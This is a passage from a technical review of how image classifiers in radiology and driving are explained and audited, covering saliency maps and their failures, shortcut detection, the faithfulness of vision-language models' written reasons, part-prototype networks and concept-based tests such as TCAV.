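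Overlap can be poor because the model relies on the wrong feature or because the map is inaccurate. A faithful map of the invented drain model overlaps poorly because it highlights the drain. But a model that relies on the lung's edge can also get a poor score if the map's grid is too coarse to show the edge. You can't distinguish these cases from the overlap score alone.

For the same reason, good overlap doesn't show that a model relied on the right features. The average outline, which contains no information about any model, covered pneumonia better than seven of the eight heat-map methods.

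Comparing several heat maps of the same model doesn't establish what it relied on either. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared methods on 20 glaucoma models. Methods based on similar calculations agreed most, while Grad-CAM and maps made by covering parts of the image correlated poorly with the others and with each other. Maps can therefore agree because their methods share the same mathematics, and when they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong.

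### Can the map and the prediction come apart?

A faithful map should change when the model's reasons for its output change. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tried to break this connection in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They trained two networks to recognise five findings on chest X-rays and examined seven heat-map methods. They then used an optimisation program to alter the pixels of each test image very slightly, with two different goals.

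In the sensitivity experiment, the program nearly always reversed the prediction while keeping the heat map similar. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, meaning they ranked almost every sick patient below almost every healthy one. Average similarities between the new and original maps were at least 0.76. In one example, the probability of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) dropped from 67.1% to 2%, while the maps hardly changed.

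In the robustness experiment, the program tried to keep the prediction the same while moving the heat to a square in the top right corner, where there is nothing to diagnose. The AUROC stayed at 0.88, and the new maps resembled the square, with average similarities of about 0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least 0.82 for every other method.

Zhang and colleagues summarised both experiments with a prediction-saliency correlation. They measured how much the prediction and the map changed for each image, then correlated the two changes across images. A value of 1 would mean that maps and predictions always change together. No method exceeded 0.26 in the sensitivity experiment or 0.13 in the robustness experiment. They reported similar conclusions for a network that classified brain tumours, using a collection of 7,022 MRI images.

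They also tested a company's research prototype without access to its internal workings, using images altered to fool three networks of their own. The prototype's average AUROC fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88. So the weakness isn't limited to networks they had trained themselves.

These numbers describe a worst case, because the program searched for images where the map and the prediction would not match. They show that such mismatches are possible, but not how often they occur on ordinary X-rays, which someone using maps in a safety argument would need to know.

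There is also reason to doubt the study's claim that experts can't see the changes. Two radiologists each tried to pick the altered image in 270 pairs. Guessing would give about 135 correct answers. The more experienced radiologist got 121, which is close to guessing, but the other got only 63. If every pair required an answer, a score that far below chance suggests that the second radiologist could often see a difference but mistook the altered image for the original.

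### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

To test whether heat maps reveal shortcuts, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted cues in the training images, including a visible tag and a slight blur, so that each cue predicted a label. They then compared explanations of these models with those of normally trained ones.

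A tester who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can make images that contain it and check whether the heat map highlights it. Without that suspicion, the tester would look at ordinary images, where the explanations gave little sign of a problem. Blur was even harder to detect because it has no particular location for a map to highlight. The maps also sometimes highlighted a cue that the model did not rely on.

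Whether a tester sees a suspicious cue can depend on the mapping method. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* presents two kinds of heat map for the same network. Both highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, where a doctor would expect signs of disease. The finer gradient maps also highlighted tubing, heart monitor wires and text on the X-ray. The researchers describe this as possible reliance on shortcuts, which is suitably cautious because they did not remove the wires and measure the scores again.

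### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on how far better mathematics could fix these problems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, two properties that designers had considered desirable. A method is complete if the heat values add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on a baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if the map of two models added together equals the sum of their separate maps.

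Integrated gradients and SHAP each have both properties. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from the baseline to the real image, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by how much the pixel changed. SHAP divides the output among features using a rule from game theory.

A model with only one input shows where the difficulty comes from. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 1, and consider three models that all output 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the real input:

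| Model | Between 0 and 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 1 | Heat | Effect of lowering the input slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises to 0.4 | Rises to 0.8 | 0.8 | Output falls |
| B | Rises to 0.8 | Stays at 0.8 | 0.8 | No change |
| C | Rises to 1.0 | Falls to 0.8 | 0.8 | Output rises |

Under completeness, the heat must be 0.8 for all three models, because that is the total difference to be explained. But each model responds differently to a small change, so nobody can tell from the 0.8 how a model will respond.

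Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. They consider a user choosing between two statements about how the model behaves near an image, for instance that changing a feature affects the output or that it doesn't. No rule that uses only the heat values can guarantee that its rates of correctly detecting effects and non-effects add up to more than 1, which is the total achieved by tossing a coin.

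The theorems assume that the class of possible models includes functions with kinks like those in the table, which is true of neural networks. They also concern guarantees that hold for every model in that class. A particular trained network could be smoother than the worst case, which could make its maps informative, but the user would need other evidence of that smoothness. Plain gradients aren't complete, and Grad-CAM removes negative values, so the theorems don't apply to either.

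Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. Lowering the input from 1 to 0.9 and comparing the outputs would distinguish all three models in the table.

### Auditing many maps at once

A single heat map may mislead, but a pattern across a thousand images might hold despite the errors in each map. OSCAR, a method that Achara and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses this idea to compare a model with a predictor of a sensitive attribute, such as sex.

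The software divides each heat map into regions, ranks the regions from most to least important, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. This produces one ranking each for the tested network, the attribute predictor and the reference network, which was trained on balanced data to detect the disease.

Two networks could rank regions alike just because both rely on the lungs, so OSCAR controls for the reference network's ranking. It uses that ranking to predict the tested network's ranking and keeps the prediction errors. It does the same for the network that predicts sex, then correlates the two sets of errors. This partial correlation is high if the regions that matter more than predicted for the tested network also matter more than predicted for the network that predicts sex.

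The researchers trained a network to recognise fluid around the lungs using 10,000 X-rays. In all but 50 of the images, the women had fluid and the men did not. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. When they added more exceptions to this pattern to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero and accuracy in the worst-performing group rose.

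The evidence that the networks used the patient's sex differed sharply, but checking whether they encoded it could not have revealed this difference, because both did. A simple classifier could read sex from the biased network's internal numbers with an AUROC of 0.924, and from the balanced network's with 0.909.

Achara and colleagues also reduced the influence of the suspicious regions inside the network and strengthened the regions linked to the task. For a network that had learned to associate blond hair with women, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%. The same adjustments in other places left it at 21.1% on average, so the location mattered. On the chest X-rays, one network design improved slightly (25.9% to 30.3%) and the other got slightly worse (34.6% to 33.4%). Despite the high correlation on X-rays, there was therefore little proof that the shortcut depended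 on those particular regions.

OSCAR tests significance by comparing the correlation with those from 10,000 random shufflings of the regions. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, and shuffling removes that similarity, so the test probably underestimates how often such agreement would occur by chance. The correlation fell as the researchers weakened the shortcut, which is better evidence than the p-values.

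An average ranking can also hide a shortcut that appears in only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate each region's contribution separately for each image. They then look for eight recurring patterns, which they call shortcut groups, and describe each image as a mixture of them.

The groups can direct a reviewer to likely mistakes. The researchers used half of the test images to estimate how often each pattern goes with an error, and ranked the other half by risk. They deliberately biased all the training sets. If the ranking were useless, the riskiest 20% of images would contain about 20% of the errors. They contained more in every case:

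| Images | Attribute linked to the label | Errors found, vision transformer | Errors found, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Breast cancer tissue | Medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| Skin lesions | Source collection | 40.2% | 31.5% |
| Birds | Land or water background | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Faces | Gender | 63.5% | 59.3% |

A ResNet is a convolutional network, and a vision transformer is a newer design that splits the image into patches and compares them.

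This looks like a practical way to save a radiologist's time, since the chest-drain case depended so much on reviewing errors. But it doesn't show that the suspicious regions caused the errors. The table uses regions that support the match between the tested network and the attribute predictor. When the researchers instead used regions that count against the match, they found slightly more of the errors in seven of the ten cases. The maps evidently help identify difficult images, whether or not the regions caused the errors. Two separately trained networks also agreed on only about 26% to 53% of the images to inspect.

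Covering regions tests their importance more directly. For the vision transformer on chest X-rays, covering the regions linked to the disease lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for random regions. Covering the regions linked to sex raised accuracy by 1.1 points and narrowed the 36.9-point accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 7.3 points, as expected if the network relied on a shortcut in those regions. On the tissue images, however, covering the suspected shortcut regions lowered accuracy and widened the gap for both designs. Differences in staining or scanners can affect a whole slide, so they are not confined to one region.

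Achara and colleagues caution that their maps do not show the true causal evidence. Both methods depend on a suitable reference network, and the 2026 study examines only one attribute at a time. The methods can strengthen or weaken a suspicion that a model relies on sex or scanner type, but they can't rule out reliance on a cue nobody has listed.

### What a written reason can show

Vision-language models can give their reasons in words, such as "The left lung has collapsed, because a thin line is visible and there are no lung markings beyond it." A reader can check such a sentence against the image much more easily than a heat map. But the model produces the sentence the same way as any other text, by choosing one likely word after another given the image and the words so far.

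If the model writes its answer first, the reason can't have influenced the answer. If the reason comes first, it might have influenced the answer, but the model can still take the answer directly from the image or the wording of the question. A model that relied on the chest drain could still write the sentence above, which would then be plausible but unfaithful.

Testers can look for this by changing something and seeing whether the answer or the reason follows:

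| Change | Result that counts against the written reason |
|---|---|
| Remove the image | The model still describes visible findings |
| Swap in another patient's image | The answer and the reason stay the same |
| Change only the feature that the reason names | The answer stays the same |
| Delete or alter the reason before the model answers | The answer stays the same |

Removing the image is the easiest and crudest of these tests. In an invented example, a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly with the images and 55% without them. Guessing would give 25%, so most of the improvement over guessing doesn't need the image. The test can show that a model ignores the image, but not which part of the image it uses, so a model that dropped to 25% could still be relying on the drain.

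Driving models can fail even this test. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark that tests vision-language models on questions about road scenes with clear images, damaged images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers without usable visual input, apparently drawing on general knowledge and hints in the questions. Unbalanced test data helped conceal this. If the car goes straight in most recorded scenes, a model that always answers "straight" will score well without any images.

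*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in leading general-purpose models answering medical image questions. The models often chose the right option after the researchers removed the image, and they sometimes supported their answers with convincing but flawed reasoning. Newer models may rely more on the image, but good benchmark scores wouldn't show that, because these models scored well too.

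For a vehicle, what matters is whether the stated reason affects how it drives. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, using models that write out their reasoning and then plan a path. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to the quality of the plans, but removing information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. The models seem to have planned mainly from the car's motion and route and relied little on their written reasoning.

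A model's written reason can match its action even when the model relied on something else, so checking that the two match is not enough. Suppose a model writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and the car slows down. The car may have slowed because its recorded speed was already falling, much like the network that learned to brake when the brake light was on. A tester would have to remove the pedestrian from the scene, keep the speed history the same, and see whether the car still slows.

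## If a model decides by comparing image parts, can it be checked part by part?

Engineers use heat maps and written reasons to explain networks that nobody designed to be readable. They can instead build a network that must calculate its answer from pieces a person can inspect, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged for high-stakes decisions. A part-prototype network does this by comparing patches of an image with prototypes, which are stored patches from the training images. In principle, a radiologist could look through the prototypes before a hospital bought the software and object to any that showed a chest drain.

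### How the comparison produces an answer

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the network that most later versions build on. It works in five steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of cells. For a bird photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the grid has 7 × 7 cells, and each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The software subtracts it from each cell's list, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives a squared distance, d².
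3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. The score is highest when the two lists are identical and approaches zero as they move apart.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score in the grid.
5. It multiplies these scores by weights, adds up the results for each class, and converts the totals into probabilities.

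Suppose a network for collapsed lungs has two prototypes. Prototype E comes from a patch showing the edge of a collapsed lung, and prototype N from a patch of healthy lung. To keep the arithmetic short, each list has two numbers, the new X-ray has three cells, and ε is 0.0001. The table gives the squared distances, using invented numbers:

| | Cell 1 (0.8, 0.1) | Cell 2 (0.5, 0.5) | Cell 3 (0.1, 0.3) | Highest similarity |
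|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.68 | log(1.01/0.0101) = 4.61 |
| N (0.2, 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.26 | log(1.18/0.1801) = 1.88 |

Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class, and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. With those weights, "collapsed" scores 4.61 − 0.5 × 1.88 = 3.67, and "not collapsed" scores 1.88 − 0.5 × 4.61 = −0.42. The probability of a collapsed lung is then 98%. Deleting prototype E would lower it to 6%.

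This last calculation is the main attraction of the design. The similarity to E is a term in the sum, so nobody has to estimate how much the answer depended on it. But the sum doesn't show what the numbers 0.8 and 0.1 in cell 1 stand for. An ordinary network produced them, and they are as hard to interpret as any other network's internal numbers.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes so that each training image has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class, and its cells are far from the prototypes of other classes. The prototypes are still only lists of numbers, so the second stage replaces each one with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class. The third stage adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the answer depends mostly on what the image resembles.

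The software shows which patch a prototype represents by stretching the grid of similarity scores over the image and drawing the smallest box that contains the highest 5% of values. Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of ordinary networks with the same backbone. In one example, it recognised a red-bellied woodpecker partly because the head matched a stored head (similarity 6.499) and the wing matched a stored wing (4.392).

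Nothing in this training favours the right features, so in the invented hospital, a cell showing a chest drain would make an excellent prototype for collapsed lungs.

### Steering the prototypes with a radiologist's marks

When Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first applied ProtoPNet to mammograms, its accuracy on validation images was high, but it based its predictions on regions without the relevant medical information. They therefore built *IAIA-BL*, a version that learns from a radiologist's marks.

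Their network, IAIA-BL, classifies the margin (the edge) of a breast mass. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is fuzzy, and a spiculated one has thin spikes radiating from it, which suggest cancer. On 30 images, a radiologist marked the parts of the margin that identified its type. Training then added a penalty with two parts:

penalty = (similarity outside the marked area, for prototypes of the correct margin type) + (similarity anywhere, for prototypes of the other types)

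For other training images, the penalty used a rougher outline of the whole mass. The researchers also replaced the single highest similarity score with the average of the highest 5%, which is nine cells in their 14 × 14 grid. The final network has 11 prototypes, few enough for a radiologist to look at them all.

IAIA-BL first scores the three margin types, then calculates the probability of cancer from those scores alone, much as a concept bottleneck model computes its answer from named concepts. Barnett and colleagues trained the cancer calculation separately so that the cancer labels could not change how the network scored spiculated margins.

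The training and test images came from 484 patients at one health system, so the test was not external validation. On 78 test images, IAIA-BL's margin label matched the radiologist's 83% of the time (95% interval 75% to 92%). Barnett and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network trained on the same data, although a test this small could miss a moderate loss.

Activation precision measures whether the network attended to the right places. It takes the 5% of pixels most similar to a prototype and calculates the share inside the radiologist's marks. If 2,000 of 2,500 such pixels lie inside, the precision is 80%. The measure doesn't penalize a prototype for missing part of the margin, because a prototype may respond to a single spike.

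By this measure, IAIA-BL highlighted relevant tissue better than Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network. The comparison favors IAIA-BL because it had learned from the radiologist's marks and the ordinary network had not. Still, the penalty acts on the similarity scores used to compute the answer, so changing the map alone can't reduce it.

### Other medical uses, and driving

Research on other medical uses has so far shown mostly that the prototypes can look sensible to doctors. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, applied ProtoPNet to breast masses and asked an expert radiologist whether the prototypes were good, their matches clinically valid, and the overall explanations relevant. He concludes that the explanations agree with a radiologist's viewpoint. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't settle whether they accurately reflect how the model decides.

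*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on part-prototype models. One model applied to fractures learned prototypes that matched types in the Weber classification, which doctors use for broken ankles. But the survey also reports that medical versions have trouble capturing the region that matters and learn many irrelevant prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) notes that researchers have also tried these models on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease and on chest X-rays.

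There is little evidence for driving perception. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on photographs of 196 car models, but naming a car's model is a different task from finding everyone on a road. Elhadri and colleagues describe part-prototype models as underexplored beyond fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart similar categories such as bird species. A pedestrian detector would need separate similarity scores for each box, so there would be no scores to check for a person it missed, which is also a problem with heat maps.

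### Does the box show what the network compared?

The receptive field of a cell is the set of pixels that can influence its numbers. If the first layer computes each cell from a 3 × 3 square of pixels, each cell's field is 3 pixels wide. If a second layer computes each cell from a 3 × 3 square of those cells, the field is 5 pixels wide, and a third such layer makes it 7. Deep networks have dozens of layers and also shrink the grid, which makes the field grow faster.

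Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that most of the networks in earlier part-prototype research had a mean receptive field of 100% of the image, so every cell depended on every pixel. The lowest mean was about 70%. The standard drawing method puts a box around only about 5% of the image, so a box around the edge of a lung could reflect a drain elsewhere in the image, as with Grad-CAM.

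The box's position is also an assumption. ProtoPNet keeps the highest similarity score wherever it occurs in the grid, so swapping the grid's rows and columns would not change any prediction. The boxes would move to different parts of the image, even though the network had made the same comparisons.

IAIA-BL may share this problem. For bird photographs, Carmichael and colleagues calculated a mean receptive field of 52.5% at the last pooling layer of VGG-16, the network design IAIA-BL is based on. IAIA-BL's own figure may differ, but a similarity score inside the radiologist's marks could well depend on pixels outside them.

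PixPNet fixes this by using the output of an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, and by drawing the exact field instead of an estimated box. To test the resulting maps, the researchers started with a random image and restored the real pixels in order of their importance on the map. They recorded how many pixels they had to restore before a prototype's similarity score recovered, with fewer pixels indicating a better map.

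| Backbone and layer | Mean receptive field | Accuracy on birds | Pixels needed, new map | Pixels needed, old map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

Reducing the field from 70.4% to 9.7% of the image lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. On a 224 × 224 image, a field of 9.7% is a square about 70 pixels wide, which is large enough for a bird's head. It might be too small for a collapsed lung, whose signs can cover a wider area.

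A small receptive field gives a reviewer a limited guarantee. PixPNet computes a class's total by adding up the similarity scores of that class's own prototypes only. Suppose a hospital's metal token lies outside the receptive fields of all the best-matching cells for a class. Erasing the token leaves those cells' scores unchanged, so the class's total can't fall. The total can still rise if the erasure makes another cell a better match, and the totals for other classes can change. The reviewer also can't tell from the guarantee which pixels inside a field produced the match.

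### Close in numbers but different to the eye

Even when the location is right, two patches can have nearly identical lists of numbers without looking alike to a person. Training makes the lists similar for patches of the same class based on any feature that helps classification, including a faint texture that a radiologist wouldn't notice.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that specially designed noise and the slight distortion from JPEG compression could both mislead ProtoPNet's comparisons. The noise demonstrates a worst case, but the JPEG distortion matters more for a hospital because ordinary software produces it. Departments can store their images differently, as Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai, so a match could depend on the file format.

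One repair is to add an explanation to each match, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does for a trained ProtoPNet. A box around a bird's wing doesn't show whether the network matched the wing's colour, shape or texture, and a good explanation would narrow that down. But the network still makes the same comparisons, so any sensitivity to compression remains.

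Another fix is to change how the model is trained. Training rewards PIPNet, a later design, for assigning two altered copies of the same image patch to the same prototype. Schlinge and colleagues compared it with ProtoPNet and with ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes. They altered brightness, contrast and colour, added noise and blur, and compressed the images. PIPNet's matches changed least in both strength and location. It was also the most accurate on birds, at 74.0% compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool.

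That makes PIPNet the best supported of these repairs, although its training protects mainly against the kinds of alteration its developers thought to include, such as small changes in brightness. It would do little to stop a model from relying on a chest drain, because both copies of a patch would still contain the drain.

### Does a prototype stay on the same part?

A reviewer who sees a prototype on a bird's head will probably assume it represents heads. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, using bird photographs in which people had marked 15 body parts.

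For each prototype and photograph, they drew a 72 × 72 pixel box around the point most similar to the prototype and recorded which parts fell inside. They called a prototype consistent if the same part was in the box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass. The stability score measures how often the box contained exactly the same parts after they added random noise to the photograph.

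Huang and colleagues also built an improved network. It calculates each species' score only from that species' own prototypes, and training encourages its deep layers to preserve the spatial pattern of the earlier ones. The table shows three of the five backbones they tested, with ProtoPNet's result first and the improved network's second:

| Backbone | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
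| ResNet-34 | 15.1 → 70.6 | 53.8 → 72.1 | 79.2% → 84.0% |
| VGG-19 | 31.6 → 56.5 | 60.4 → 63.5 | 78.0% → 82.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 21.2 → 72.0 | 58.2 → 71.8 | 80.1% → 86.5% |

With ResNet-34, only about 300 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were consistent. Someone who looked at a few well-chosen examples could easily have missed this.

Most of the improvement on that backbone came from simpler changes. Huang and colleagues first replaced the similarity formula, trained the prototypes of each species to differ from one another, and adjusted the training settings. These changes raised consistency from 15.1 to 52.9. Restricting each species to its own prototypes raised it to 67.5, and preserving the spatial pattern added the last three points.

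Carmichael and colleagues point out that the box is the same size for every network, whatever its receptive field. Since the box's centre comes from the stretched similarity grid, a high consistency score means that the box stays on the same part, but the network may still be comparing something else. Consistency also can't distinguish a good feature from a shortcut, since a prototype that landed on the hospital's metal token in every X-ray would score perfectly.

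Using the scores in medicine would require experts to mark anatomical parts on many images. A manufacturer could start with a few structures, such as the lung edge, the ribs and any tubes. It could then check, for example, whether the prototypes it describes as "lung edge" consistently match the lung edge across images.

### When the drawing is at fault

An inaccurate visualisation can also make a sound network look faulty. If a prototype responds to a bird's beak but the box marking the match also covers the branch behind it, a reviewer may conclude that the network relies on branches. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that imprecise boxes can give a false impression of bias in ProtoPNet and in ProtoTree, which arranges the comparisons in a decision tree.

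The proposed fix is to draw the patches with better heat maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) distributes a prototype's similarity score backwards through the layers to the pixels. A deletion test removes the pixels that a map marks as important and measures the effect on the score. Both methods identified the important pixels more faithfully than the original boxes did in this test.

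Carmichael and colleagues obtained mixed results for PRP on the pixel-restoring test that PRP's developers had introduced. On a ResNet-18, the similarity score recovered after 25.4% of the pixels were restored with PRP, compared with 96.8% with the original method. On a ResNet-50, PRP needed all of the pixels and the original method needed 97.8%. The map based on receptive fields did better on both networks, needing 4.1% on the ResNet-18 and 72.8% on the ResNet-50.

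Replacing the boxes with heat maps also brings back the question of whether a heat map is faithful. The question is narrower here because the map has to explain only one similarity score instead of the whole answer.

### How many parts make up one answer?

Chen and colleagues' woodpecker explanation is easy to follow because it shows only a few of the model's comparisons. A complete account of one class's score in a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes contains 2,000 similarity scores and 2,000 weights. PixPNet reduces this to ten scores per class by dropping the weights and the prototypes of other classes.

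Many of ProtoPNet's weights are close to zero, so the number of prototypes that noticeably affect a score depends on the task. When Schlinge and colleagues tested it on birds, 99.3% of the weights were practically zero, which works out to roughly 14 prototypes per species on average. When they trained it to recognise 49 visible attributes of animals, several of which can appear in the same picture, only 18.3% of the weights were near zero. Each attribute's score therefore depended on about 400 of the 490 prototypes, and nearly half of the remaining weights were negative.

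This is a bad sign for chest X-rays, where a patient can also have several findings at once. Nobody can meaningfully check 400 parts of an answer one by one. PIPNet did much better on the same task, with about 27 prototypes per attribute and no negative weights. Schlinge and colleagues caution that they didn't reproduce each network's best training conditions, so a carefully trained ProtoPNet might need fewer prototypes.

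Their other measurements suggest that ProtoPNet's internal numbers mostly represent general shape and colour rather than distinct parts. Elhadri and colleagues identify the quality and number of prototypes as the field's main problem, and find that researchers still lack standard ways to evaluate them. Part-prototype networks have also not become competitive with methods that explain ordinary networks after training.

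### What follows from a prototype that looks right?

Suppose a radiologist looks through a network's prototypes and finds only plausible patches of lung edge. She can calculate exactly how much each similarity score contributed to an answer. If the network has small receptive fields and the software draws them correctly, she also knows which pixels could have affected each match, but she can't yet conclude that the lung edge produced it.

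A suspicious prototype also calls for caution, because it may be a drawing error, and deleting it may not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues proposed automatically removing prototypes whose nearest patches come from several classes, since these usually show background. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on bird images, it removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, but the rest overlapped the background about as much as before. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point, which is within the variation between training runs.

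Some later methods let people remove or retrain bad prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues note that this works only if each prototype represents one clear thing, because a person can't sensibly judge a prototype that responds to both lung edges and drains.

A tester has to change the image to find out what a prototype responds to. This test can be more informative with a part-prototype network than with an ordinary one, because the tester can record each similarity score as well as the final answer. In the worked example, the X-ray matched the lung-edge prototype with a score of 4.61. Suppose a tester erases a chest drain but leaves the lung untouched, and this score falls to 1 while the healthy-lung score stays the same. The probability of a collapsed lung would drop from 98% to 21%, and the tester would know that the "lung edge" prototype had been responding largely to the drain.

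## Do checks on named concepts and internal features cover the whole decision?

A prototype is an image without a caption, so someone still has to decide what it represents. Radiologists' rules refer to named properties. For example, they grade a knee as badly arthritic if the joint space has narrowed and the bone has grown spurs. Concept checks look for such properties inside a model, so that an expert can compare the model's reasoning with a textbook.

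### Looking for a concept in a trained network

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors. These are the basis of TCAV, the method that gave colour an importance of 1.0 in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with red and green bars. The method works on a finished network without retraining it:

1. The tester collects images that show the concept and random images for comparison. Sometimes 30 examples are enough.
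2. The network processes both sets, and the tester records its internal numbers at one layer. Each image becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers.
3. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of points. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept images.
4. The tester measures how quickly the model's score for a class rises when an image's point moves in that direction.

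The last step uses a directional derivative:

sensitivity(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the list of internal numbers for image x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those numbers into the score. If the score's slopes at a are (3, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0, so moving towards the concept raises the score.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a sensitivity above zero. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 1.0, so a high score doesn't mean the concept has a large effect. Because any set of images produces some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

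One study applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. Consistent with this, it often graded these mild cases as grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. A later study of the same disease, *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024), compared each concept with 20 sets of images that lacked it.

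The match between the aneurysm score and the grading errors suggests that aneurysms influence the grade, but nobody tested this by removing them from the photographs. TCAV changes the model's internal numbers instead of the image, and only by a tiny amount, so it can miss a cue whose effect has levelled off, as gradient maps can. The concept vector can also combine several properties. If most of the example images of collapsed lungs contain drains, the "collapsed lung" vector will partly represent drains.

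Schwalbe and colleagues use a related idea to check person detectors. They train small extra classifiers to locate body parts, such as heads and arms, from a detector's internal numbers. They then test a rule, for example that the detector should report a person wherever there is a body part. A violation can reveal a pedestrian the detector missed, which is hard to do with heat maps. But locating a head this way shows only that the network encodes it. The detector may still rely on the pavement to decide that a person is present.

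### Ranking thousands of possible concepts

TCAV tests concepts that someone has thought of. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends TCAV to search for unexpected ones. Its method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), tests lists such as the 20,000 most common English words, plus dermatology terms.

VCR uses a separate model, OpenCLIP, to score how well every word matches every image, so nobody has to collect example images for each word. It then finds the direction in the tested model's internal numbers that best predicts each word's scores, and measures how the probability of an answer such as "malignant" changes along that direction. It repeats this on resampled images. Testing 20,000 words at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would produce many false alarms, so VCR requires p < 0.0000025.

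Searching for words that correlate with the model's answers would be easier, but it could flag a feature the model ignores, such as a side marker that usually appears in pneumonia images at the auditor's hospital.

To test VCR on this problem, the researchers trained the OpenFlamingo model to label pictures of simple shapes. In training, one feature always indicated "positive". A second feature appeared in 10% of the positive pictures and 90% of the negative ones, so it counted against "positive". In the audit pictures, they reversed this pattern, so the second feature appeared in 80% of the positive pictures and 20% of the negative ones. VCR correctly reported that the second feature lowered the model's score in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method based on correlation.

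This is good evidence that VCR measures something closer to dependence than correlation does. However, VCR failed on features defined by position, such as left and right, and the researchers left these out of the 60 trials. For two of the remaining six pairs, the expected names weren't significant, and the researchers replaced them after seeing which words ranked highest ("empty" and "filled" became "loops" and "spots"). An auditor can't correct names that way without already knowing the right answer.

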